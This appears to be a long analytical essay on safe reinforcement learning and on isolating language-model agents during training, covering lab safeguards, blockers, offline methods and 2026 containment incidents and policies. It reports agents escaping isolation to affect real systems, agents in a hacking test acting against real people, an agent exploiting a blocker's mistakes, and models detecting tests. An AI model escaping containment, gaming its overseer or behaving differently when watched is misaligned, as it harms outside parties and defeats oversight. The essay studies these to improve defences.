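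One alternative is to learn from accidents after they happen. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) let an agent explore. Whenever it breaks a safety requirement too often, their method builds small simulations of how it went wrong, and the agent practises in these before exploring again. In their preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms. Nobody has to anticipate the hazards, but Ji and Filieri assume that the agent discovers unsafe states only by visiting them, so the method cannot prevent the first accident of a given kind.

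The best reply is that a broadly trained model can have learned about a hazard that is missing from the task's data and that the engineers didn't think of. Somebody has probably filmed or written about a laser sensor failing on a shiny surface, so a model trained on much of the internet's text and video may have learned about it. That model could suggest the apron, show what happens, or both. The earlier argument about untried actions still holds, but it applies only to an algorithm that has nothing but the log.

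I find this reply convincing in principle, and the two confirmed robot scenes give it some support. But neither Google DeepMind's robot tests nor Waymo's examples show a model finding a hazard that its designers had not considered. Choromanski and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of ambiguity to look for, including a person in the robot's workspace. Waymo's fleet may never have recorded an elephant, but its engineers generate such scenes from written descriptions, so someone had to think of including one. Developers who can simulate almost any scene still need a way to choose which ones to generate.

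In a fair test, one team could collect accidents that happened after the model's training data ended, and another team, who knew nothing about them, could have the model search for dangers in the same settings. This would measure how often the model proposes the right hazard. The test would also have to count false alarms, because a model that flags everything finds every hazard but gives engineers far too much to check. Real trials with dummies and props could then measure how often the model predicts the right outcome, both for scenes it rates as dangerous and for scenes it rates as safe.

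Even if the model found 60 out of 60 hidden hazards, it could plausibly still be missing 5% of hazards like them. A perfect result would also be weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has discovered yet, because every hidden hazard would be one that had already hurt somebody or been noticed in time.

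## Controlled labs and the return to learning in the world

A controlled lab is a suitable place to test the factory cart with a dummy in a shiny apron. It is a real setting in which people have limited how bad the result of any action can be. Because the physics is real, nobody has to model friction or laser reflections correctly, as they would in a simulator. The agent's mistakes also do little damage, whereas in deployment they could do much more.

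Agents take dangerous actions in a lab, so Premise 2 of the argument for learning away from the world (no dangerous action reaches the world during training) holds only if the effects of those actions stay inside the lab. The lab must therefore contain the effects of the worst action available to the agent, even if no sensible policy would take it.

### What keeps the limit in place

Suppose a legged robot practises walking while attached to an overhead rope that catches it when it falls. The rope can catch the robot whatever the policy does, provided it is strong enough. If the robot drops half a metre before the rope tightens, and the rope then stretches by 5 centimetres, the average pull during the stop is 0.55/0.05 = 11 times the robot's weight. A rope that easily holds the robot at rest may therefore snap. The rope also changes what the robot learns. If the policy relies on the rope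 for support, the robot may fall over without it.

A closed test track relies on distance, fences and rules about who may enter. At 108 kilometres an hour, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 66 metres to stop, so 100 metres of empty ground is enough if the car brakes hard. But an untrained policy may accelerate instead. Safety then depends on keeping the gate shut and on having either a barrier that can stop the car at its top speed or a cut-off switch that the policy can't override.

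Flying a quadcopter high above the ground gives a pilot time to take over if something goes wrong. Ignoring air resistance, a quadcopter that loses all lift at 50 metres takes 3.2 seconds to reach the ground. A pilot who reacts within a second can take over after it has fallen about 5 metres, but a quadcopter flying at 5 metres would hit the ground in that time. Rescue also requires a working radio link and working motors. If either fails, flying over an empty field limits the loss to the quadcopter itself. Nets are a simpler safeguard, and *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) reports tests of a drone inside a netted area, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in new environments.

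Real trials are also slow. Bounding a risk at one in a million requires three million failure-free trials, which would take ten robots more than eight years at 100 trials a day each. Developers therefore tend to do most of the training in simulation and use the lab to refine and test the result.

### Two policies and a rule for switching

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, turned this practice into a training method. Their robot has to reach a target in a room without touching anything, using a camera and no map. The method has five steps:

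1. In simulation, a task policy learns to reach the target in many rooms with randomly arranged furniture (a form of domain randomisation). A separate backup policy learns only to stay away from obstacles.
2. Alongside the backup policy, a network learns to estimate how dangerous each action is.
3. Whenever the task policy proposes an action that looks too dangerous, the backup policy's action replaces it.
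4. The robot moves to lab rooms that resemble the ones where it will work. Training continues there with the switching rule always on.
5. A formula converts the lab results into a minimum success rate for new rooms of the same kind.

The danger estimate in step 2 works like the feasibility estimates in offline safe learning. It is the greatest danger the robot will face after an action if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Here the danger at any moment is minus the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. If an action would at best take the robot past a chair with 6 centimetres to spare, its danger is −0.06. With a threshold of −0.10, the backup policy takes over whenever the predicted clearance is below 10 centimetres, as it is in this case. An action that leaves 15 centimetres goes ahead.

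Because distance varies by degree, the network can learn from near misses, while other methods record only whether the robot crashed and so have to learn from crashes. When Hsu and colleagues mapped the danger estimates around obstacles, the other methods missed many unsafe positions or identified them only when the robot was very close, leaving it little room to turn away.

At the start of each run, the robot draws a random code, and in simulation the task policy learns to take different routes for different codes. In the lab, the networks stay fixed and training changes only which codes the robot tends to draw. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes this as finding the best skills among those the robot already has. A robot that never learned to back out of a narrow gap in simulation therefore won't learn to do so in the lab.

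The lab in these experiments was simulated because the formula in step 5 needs at least a few hundred rooms to give a useful result, and real ones would have been expensive. The results test the switching rule and the formula, but they don't show how well a physical lab limits harm. Hsu and colleagues expect companies with large training resources to be able to use real environments.

Their method reduced safety violations during lab training by 4% to 77%, depending on the setting, compared with the methods that learn from crashes. In unseen test rooms, the reduction was 26% to 54%, but in the most realistic furnished rooms it was only 23% and 28%. Adding a penalty to the reward made little difference, which fits the earlier argument about penalties.

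More caution did not always help. In the realistic rooms, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of test runs with a threshold of −0.05, 78.6% with −0.10 and 76.2% with −0.15. In one run with the strictest threshold, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and towards a wall, where it got stuck. A learned backup policy makes accidents rarer, but it can't serve as the limit that defines a lab. In a real room, that limit would come from something like a light, slow robot and padded furniture.

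### A guarantee for rooms like the lab's

The formula in step 5 comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well something learned from a sample will work on new cases. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for reaching the target, and any collision reduces the score to 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average score in new rooms ≥ average score in lab rooms − √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

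where N is the number of lab rooms, P₀ is the distribution of codes before the lab stage and P is the distribution after it. KL is the divergence between them, so the guarantee gets weaker the more the lab stage changes the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of lab runs, the divergence is 5 and δ is 0.01, the value Hsu and colleagues used. The guaranteed success rate is then about 82% with 1,000 lab rooms and about 65% with 100.

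In the realistic rooms, the guaranteed rate of collision-free runs was 79.4%, compared with 36.7% for an earlier method without a backup policy. For reaching the target safely, the figures were 78.6% and 36.6%. (The same 78.6% also appears as the average measured success rate at the −0.10 threshold, although Hsu and colleagues state that measured success was above the guarantee in every setting. The two numbers may come from different training runs.)

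This is an improvement, but the guarantee still allows a collision in one run out of five. A tighter version of the formula, used in practice, helps most when failures are rare. Even that version could guarantee a failure rate below one in a million only if the policy went through about 13.5 million lab rooms without a failure and the lab stage left it unchanged.

The guarantee also assumes that the lab rooms and the rooms in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a tenth of the homes where the robot will work have a glass door, and no lab room has one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score across all the homes can be up to 0.1 lower than the formula gives, so a guarantee of 78.6% drops to 68.6%. In general, the guarantee can drop by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions of rooms. Even a tiny difference matters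 for catastrophes. If one home in 100,000 has a feature that always leads to a fatal accident, that feature alone makes the risk ten times the target of one in a million.

Measuring that distance requires a good sample of the places where the robot will work. Hsu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each. The robot did better with their method than with rival methods, and they report that the results agreed with their guarantees. But even if none of the thirty runs had ended in a collision, a collision rate of nearly 10% would remain plausible. If runs in the same room tend to succeed or fail together, the thirty runs are closer to ten independent trials, and a rate of 26% would remain plausible.

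A physical lab makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because its safety measures make it different from the world outside. The barrier around the robot arm keeps workers out, and the quadcopter flies too high to hit the trees and walls it will later have to avoid. Engineers can add dummies, foam walls or volunteers in protective clothing. These reduce the difference but don't remove it, since people walk around a robot differently when they know it is under test.

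### Why performance can drop when learning resumes

After offline or simulated training, engineers can freeze the policy or let it keep learning from its own actions. Continued learning after offline training is called offline-to-online fine-tuning. In either case, continued learning can correct errors that no log or simulator would reveal, but performance sometimes drops first.

The pump example shows how pessimism can cause this. Conservative Q-learning estimated the medium rate's value at 5.44, although its true value is 7. Suppose that during fine-tuning the pump happens to try a rate halfway between low and medium, and accurately scores it at 6. That is higher than the medium rate's estimate, so the policy switches to the halfway rate. The average score then falls from 7 to 6 until the medium rate's estimate rises above 6.

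Engineers can speed this up by removing the pessimistic penalty, but the penalty also held down the estimate for the lethal high rate. Without it, the network may extrapolate to 8 again, and this time the pump would act on the estimate. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this return of overestimation a major unsolved problem. It could kill a patient in a hospital, whereas in a game it causes a temporary drop in the score.

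Further learning can also erase the agent's caution. Saunders and colleagues measured this in the video game Pong, where they defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. They counted how often a trained agent tried to move the paddle there while a safeguard blocked its attempts.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
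| At random, by its policy's probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, by its policy's probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when learning and random choice were both turned off. In the agent that was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, long after it had mastered the game. Once it rarely made the mistake, it had little recent experience of the penalty and gradually forgot the penalty. The same could happen to a policy that learned caution from logged data, unless fine-tuning keeps replaying that data.

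### Blocking actions, screening them and correcting them

Saunders and colleagues' remedy was to have a person check every action the agent proposed, starting from the first step. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the blocker had learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently. Because the blocker kept checking every action, it didn't matter if the agent forgot to avoid the catastrophic ones.

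The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where it must not shoot its own defences. The Pong blocker also worked with other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker had not learned to recognise this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training labels, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero. Training had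 led the agent to exploit the blocker's mistakes, much as training in simulation leads agents to exploit a simulator's bugs.

Human time is the other obstacle. The total time needed is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs and by the number of ordinary frames per catastrophic one. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about four and a half hours, which was feasible only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. An agent with earlier training might attempt one in every 100,000 frames, and the same calculation then gives about 110 days of continuous watching. Better offline or simulated training therefore makes the blocker take longer to teach. One way around this is to train the blocker on an agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes, while a person or a simulator keeps that agent from doing harm.

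The person also has to react fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. But a car crash on a wet road may become unavoidable several seconds before it happens.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, replaced the person with a network that estimates the probability of failure after each action. They trained it with conservative Q-learning's penalty reversed, so that it overestimates the danger of unfamiliar actions. The agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimated danger is below a threshold ε. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

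The threshold adjusts according to ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the failure rate that people are willing to accept per episode, V is the failure rate in the previous round of training and γ is the discount factor. With χ = 5%, V = 3% and γ = 0.99, ε is 0.0002. If the failure rate rises above 5%, ε becomes negative. No probability can be negative, so the agent always takes the least dangerous action available.

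On five kinds of simulated robot task, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved a limit on the failure rate after each update, but one term in it is √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)², where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C measures how much the new policy can change the danger in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that term is 1,400 × ε_C. The limit is then above 100%, and so useless, unless ε_C is below about 0.0007 or the network overestimates danger by enough to compensate.

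They state that an agent with no earlier data can't achieve zero failures this way, any more than it could with penalties. Data from a log or a simulator can give the network a head start, but only for the kinds of failure in that data.

Durkin and colleagues correct each of the trained policy's actions just before the plant carries it out, without changing the policy itself. Their example is a simulated chemical reactor that makes polymers and can overheat uncontrollably at around 365 kelvin. A network trained on the log predicts a cost, defined as the distance from the target temperature plus the distance from the target polymer concentration. The correction moves the action slightly in the direction that lowers this cost. If the predicted cost rises by 0.5 for each extra degree of coolant temperature and the step size is 2, the correction lowers the coolant setting by one degree.

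The researchers designed the network so that, in each state, its predicted cost has a single minimum as the action changes. This made its predictions less accurate than an ordinary network's, with an average error of 2.20 instead of 0.47, but its corrections worked better. The two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant, which shows that predicting cost accurately doesn't guarantee good recommendations.

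On a scale where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 the best, the correction raised a cloned policy's average score from 39.5 to 71.3. It barely changed the average for implicit Q-learning, from 92.0 to 92.3. During start-up, the implicit Q-learning policy's average fell slightly, but its worst run, which matters more for safety, improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

However, the cost in this experiment doesn't measure danger. When the target is 355 kelvin, a reactor five degrees too hot has the same cost as one five degrees too cold, although only the hot one is closer to overheating. The network also learns from the same log as the policy, so it has no independent evidence about actions that nobody took. The network's main advantage is that the policy stays fixed and can't forget anything.

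Of these three protections, only the human overseer can prevent the first accident of a new kind, because a person may recognise a danger that is missing from the data. But people are the slowest and most expensive option, so it makes sense to use them mainly when the agent encounters something unfamiliar, as Saunders and colleagues suggest. The system that decides when to call a person must then never miss a new danger, which is nearly as hard as recognising the danger itself.

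### A finished policy or a starting point?

Most offline methods keep the policy close to the data and treat it as finished once training ends. Ni and colleagues argue that this goal is incomplete when a policy will go on learning. They think offline training should then produce a good starting point, a policy that can remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions that might be good, and correct itself when they turn out badly. A policy that takes its recent history into account can do some of this without further training, because its behaviour can change while its network stays fixed.

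They argue mainly that caution in training can be hard to undo. If a conservative method gives an action almost no probability, the agent may never try it again, even if it would have been excellent. They cite evidence from language models that later reinforcement learning often changes how often existing behaviours occur and rarely discovers new ones. They also note that conditions change after the data are collected, and that a fixed policy can't respond when small errors take it into unfamiliar states.

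They favour a Bayesian approach. The algorithm assigns probabilities to a range of possible worlds that fit the log, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward across them. This addresses the problem that different worlds can produce the same log, because the agent learns which world it is in as it acts. It tries an uncertain action when the expected value of finding out what happens is greater than the expected loss from trying it.

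This rule can go badly wrong when the possible outcomes include a catastrophe. Suppose that the high infusion rate is lethal with probability p, that one trial would show whether it is, and that the hospital will treat N patients. If the rate is harmless, each patient gains one point. If it is lethal, the first patient scores −100 instead of 7, a loss of 107. The trial is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × N > 107 × p. With one patient, p has to be below 1/108, as in the earlier calculation. With 10,000 patients, the agent would try the high rate even if the probability that it was lethal were 98.9%.

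Ni and colleagues don't recommend anything like this. They say adaptive policies can remain averse to risk and that some conservatism may still be necessary. But a larger penalty for death only changes how many patients it takes to make the trial worthwhile. To rule the trial out, the designers have to forbid any action that might plausibly be lethal, whatever the agent could learn from it, which brings back pessimism for the actions where it matters most.

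There is also little evidence yet on how well such policies work. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper without new experiments, notes that few benchmarks measure whether an offline policy improves during use, and that earlier work on adaptability has mostly used very simple problems or modified versions of existing tasks.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because where an agent should explore depends on the worst harm an experiment could cause. A warehouse robot that tries a new grip on a cardboard box risks denting the box, and in such cases Ni and colleagues' case is strong. When an experiment could kill someone, the agent should explore in a lab, if one exists. The deployed policy can still use its memory to become more careful, for example by slowing down when the floor turns out to be slippery.

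A finished policy can also build up a longer safety record, because the zero-failure bound applies only to a policy that stays the same. If a company freezes its carts' policy and the carts complete 100,000 shifts without an injury, the company can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below 3 in 100,000 shifts. If it instead retrains the policy every week, and the carts complete 2,000 shifts between retrainings, a perfect record can only establish with the same confidence that each version's injury rate is below 3 in 2,000 shifts.

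## Isolated training environments for language-model agents

Developers who train software agents need an isolated environment, which is a computing environment built so that the agent's actions cannot affect outside systems. The distance, barriers or ropes that limit what a robot can damage in a physical lab do not limit a software agent, which can affect a machine on another continent if it has a network connection.

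A language model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of text to predict what comes next. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular tasks. Premise 2 of the argument for learning away from the world is that no dangerous action reaches the world during training. This premise needed little thought when the tasks were answering questions or solving equations, because the model only wrote text, which a program scored.

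A language-model agent can use tools to open web pages, run code, send messages and use accounts. If it sends an email from a working account during training, somebody receives it. Training also takes a great many attempts, and the agent performs poorly in the early ones, so with live tools even a rare mistake, such as deleting a stranger's file, would happen many times. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI considers the live web useful for teaching browsing, but thinks it also gives a capable, misaligned agent (one that doesn't behave as its developers intend) opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control.

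### Substitutes for a live system

The simplest substitute for a live system is a fixed transcript, a record of the tool calls that a person or an older agent made and the responses to them. An agent can use transcripts to learn the format of a tool call, a sensible order of steps and the wording of real error messages. But transcripts are logged data, so they don't show what a "delete account" button does if nobody pressed it.

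In a closed code environment, the agent runs real commands on a machine that holds only copies of the software and files it needs. The agent can change a program, test it and read the actual errors, so what it learns about programming is mostly true. Engineers can extend this to websites by hosting a working copy of a shop or a forum with invented customers. No one depends on the copied files, so the agent's mistakes don't hurt anyone. If the agent deletes a database, the engineers reset the machine to restore it for the next attempt, and the agent loses reward only if the scoring program checks the database. Because every error can be undone this way, the agent never experiences a permanent loss.

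A web cache is a store of previously downloaded pages. An agent can learn to find information among real, messy pages by searching the cache and following links. It can't alter anything on the original sites, because they never receive its requests. But the agent can only open pages that the cache contains. If the cache holds 98% of the pages an agent is likely to request, all 30 pages needed for a task will be there only about 0.98^30 = 55% of the time, assuming the gaps are independent. Pages that a site creates in response to a visitor are harder to store. A form with ten yes-or-no questions allows 1,024 different submissions, each of which could lead to a different page.

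Another option is to have a second language model imitate the tool. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which uses written descriptions of each tool's inputs and outputs instead of working code. When the agent called a tool, a language model wrote a plausible response, such as a bank's confirmation of a transfer. Another model then judged from the transcript whether the agent had acted safely. ToolEmu also has an adversarial version that invents circumstances in which a careless agent would do harm.

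Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu for testing, but the same arrangement could let agents practice with tools that are too dangerous or laborious to set up. A second model writes the result of each action, so no money moves and no message is sent. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen, so nearly a third were false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many real dangers ToolEmu missed.

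*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea for training. In its system, DreamGym, a language model reasons step by step about what an action would do, then writes the next state and the reward. DreamGym starts with recorded interactions, adds synthetic ones as training goes on, and generates new tasks that challenge the agent. On WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers host themselves, DreamGym's agents beat every alternative by more than 30%. In settings where ordinary reinforcement learning was feasible but resource-intensive, they matched agents that had trained on real interactions.

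DreamGym is good evidence that agents can become competent without practising on a live system, but weaker evidence about safety, because its scores count completed tasks. The same model generates the consequences of the agent's actions and the rewards, so if it leaves out some harm, the agent loses no reward for causing it.

### One permit application on three websites

Suppose an agent has to renew a resident's parking permit on a town's website, making exactly one payment of £60. It fills in the form and presses "Pay and submit". Each press registers with a probability of 0.95. One policy presses the button once, and another presses it twice to be sure.

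On the live site, the policy that presses once makes exactly one payment 95% of the time. With the policy that presses twice, both presses register in 0.95² ≈ 90% of cases, and the resident pays twice. An agent that trained on the live site and received a point for each correct payment would learn to press once, but only after charging real people twice. Although the town could refund them, other mistakes, such as sending someone's home address to a stranger, are harder to undo.

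The cached copy shows the same form and returns a stored confirmation page whenever a press registers. It has no payment system, so the agent gets its point for reaching the confirmation page. Pressing once succeeds 95% of the time and pressing twice succeeds 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time, so training favours pressing twice.

In the imitation, a second language model writes the page that follows. Its training data probably included examples of duplicate payments, so it may write that the resident has paid twice, in which case the agent gets no point. If this happens in a fraction r of the cases where both presses register, pressing twice earns an average of 0.9975 − 0.9025r points. This is less than the 0.95 earned by pressing once when r exceeds about 5%.

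| Where the agent trains | Score for pressing once | Score for pressing twice | Policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | 0.95 | 0.095 | Once |
| Cached copy | 0.95 | 0.9975 | Twice |
| Imitation, r = 10% | 0.95 | 0.907 | Once |

Premise 2 held because nobody paid for anything in the cached copy. Premise 3, that what the agent learns about danger is true of the world, failed, and the finished policy would charge nine out of ten residents twice.

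The imitation did surprisingly well, given that it overlooked the second payment nine times out of ten. Such frequent errors are tolerable only because they vary from one attempt to the next. If the town has an unusual rule, for example that a new application immediately cancels the old permit even when the payment fails, nothing would lead the imitating model to include it in any attempt. More practice applications would then not help the agent learn the rule.

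Engineers could repair the cached copy by adding a small database that counts payments, which would turn it into a closed code environment, but they would first have to realise that duplicate payments matter. The copy would still lack the cancellation rule unless somebody at the town hall told the engineers about it.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

Isolation failed more than once in 2026, and agents affected real systems their developers didn't own, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

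On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set new requirements for stronger isolation of any research job that runs code written by a model, and for network controls that prevent one compromised component from opening a route to the internet on its own. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. It paused training of its most capable models again after another failure on 20 September, and resumed on 1 October.

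Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has removed live internet access from its internal evaluations. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* cites this as an example of other developers tightening security.

OpenAI announced a broader change on 23 October. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for training and evaluating frontier models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents there still have web browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but none of these connects to the live internet. The agents browse indexed and cached pages instead, and may communicate only with other authorised agents. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that OpenAI also uses simulated internet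 environments. The company is therefore combining several of the substitutes above, which makes sense because each has different gaps.

OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and most evaluation. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget points out that the company hasn't described those safeguards. Without a stated condition, if OpenAI later reconnects the agents, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because safety improved or because of commercial pressure.

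The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it too. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to go beyond their task and act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. The institute was ready to resume most evaluation activity by 1 October, after tightening its internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests. Premise 2 can therefore be false even if every barrier works, because the designers may deliberately leave a route open.

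### Three stages of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's development into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolated environments.
2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work.
3. **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company can use it.

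OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment to prevent harm. A working barrier stops a harmful action whatever its cause, whether the agent misunderstood its task or pursued a goal nobody intended.

Internal deployment removes much of that barrier. Employees can give the model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Protection then depends more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

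This order is reasonable, since developers know more about a model by the time it reaches anything valuable. But it only postpones the agent's first contact with live systems. If the permit agent learned to press twice on cached pages, a resident could pay double the first time an employee used it for a real application. A safety review could catch this, but only with a test that counts payments. Much of the review's evidence also comes from the research stage, where a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

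### Isolation is an engineering claim

By definition, no action in a perfectly isolated environment affects anything outside it. Whether a particular environment is isolated depends on its software, hardware and settings, and it may not be. Premise 2 is about the actual environment, so the conclusion that training will cause no catastrophe is only as reliable as the engineering that isolates that environment.

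Containing a language-model agent is also harder than containing a robot. A fence around a test track only has to stop a car that drives into it, because the car won't search for gaps. IANS reports that OpenAI now requires its limits to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. An agent can make such attempts without any wish to escape, because training can lead it to use a gap in the barrier if doing so raises its score, as happened with the blocker's mistakes in Road Runner.

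Developers combine several barriers to make up for the weakness of each. OpenAI lists sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and perimeters that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. If three barriers each failed to stop 1 attempt in 1,000, and their failures were independent, 1 attempt in a billion would get through. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three shared a flaw, perhaps because the same person configured them, most of the risk would come from that flaw. The chance of failure would then be about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

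OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet. These tests give much better evidence about the barriers than an absence of accidents does, because the models are looking for gaps. But the zero-failure bound (3/n after n independent trials) doesn't apply, because a thousand attempts by one model may repeat the same few ideas, and the next model may have better ones. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may find unknown weaknesses.

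Confidence in a barrier can also lead developers to drop other protections. The models in the Hugging Face incident ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in an isolated test area, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Suppose isolation stops all but 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. If the agent attempts 100 times as many without its guardrails, then isolating it and removing the guardrails reduces harm only tenfold, whereas isolating it with the guardrails on would reduce harm a thousandfold. Some tests require a model without guardrails, but developers then need a stronger barrier to compensate.

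OpenAI similarly concludes from the incident that it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings. Under rules it published in August, detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November, OpenAI added a system called Control Room, which prevents further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

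An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in the hour those August limits allow, and another seven before Control Room took effect. Many alerts will probably come sooner. Even so, monitoring that responds after an action can only limit the damage, so preventing a catastrophe requires stopping the first harmful action before it takes effect.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for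 aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The guidelines cover what training rewards as well as what it confines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. Developers should:

- clean their training tasks, using both agents and people, so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, and penalise attempts to exploit the environment;
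- track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which work must stop;
- attack their own isolation with versions of the model from the current run, including services inside the boundary such as the web cache;
- store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
- monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically before it does harm.

The web cache belongs on that list because the agent constantly sends it requests. The cache replaces the live web, but it is also software on the agent's side of the barrier, so its flaws add to the risk.

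OpenAI requires part of this internally. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case by November. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company also says that its large-scale attacks on its own defences count as evidence in these safety cases.

A safety case is useful even if its probabilities are rough, because developers have to state premise 2 as a claim about a particular run. They must list what the agent can reach, explain why the barriers should hold against this model, and decide what would make them stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a run with an excellent safety case could still produce the agent that charges residents twice.

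### Is the loss of the live web worth it?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that if companies went further and physically disconnected data centres from the internet, research teams would practically have to move to wherever the data centres are. He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*.

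Others think complete disconnection may be necessary, at least for testing. In July, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities.

OpenAI's approach falls between these positions. In October, the company considered complete isolation not yet feasible because some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections. An OpenAI security engineer, posting anonymously, had explained that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly change the environments. The engineer still thought the problem could be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

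Even this partial isolation is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of jobs were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. Both support Adler's concern about overhead. His point about acting alone is now a little weaker because Anthropic has also restricted internet access, though the two companies' measures differ.

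Copied websites go out of date, but developers can fix this fairly easily by downloading the pages again. If 1% of the websites an agent will use change in some important way each week, about 23% will have changed after six months. However, even new copies don't reproduce the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, a copy of the permit form downloaded this morning still has no payment system behind it.

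The loss of usefulness is harder to judge. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and operate apps for people, so it has a strong commercial reason to want its training to carry over to live sites. Its willingness to train without live sites suggests that it expects the loss to be tolerable. DreamGym's results make this plausible for completing tasks, but as UNN notes, it is still unknown how well OpenAI's approach will work compared with letting models use the open internet. Isolation can also make evaluations less accurate. A hacking test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker with access could do, which is why AISI had allowed access.

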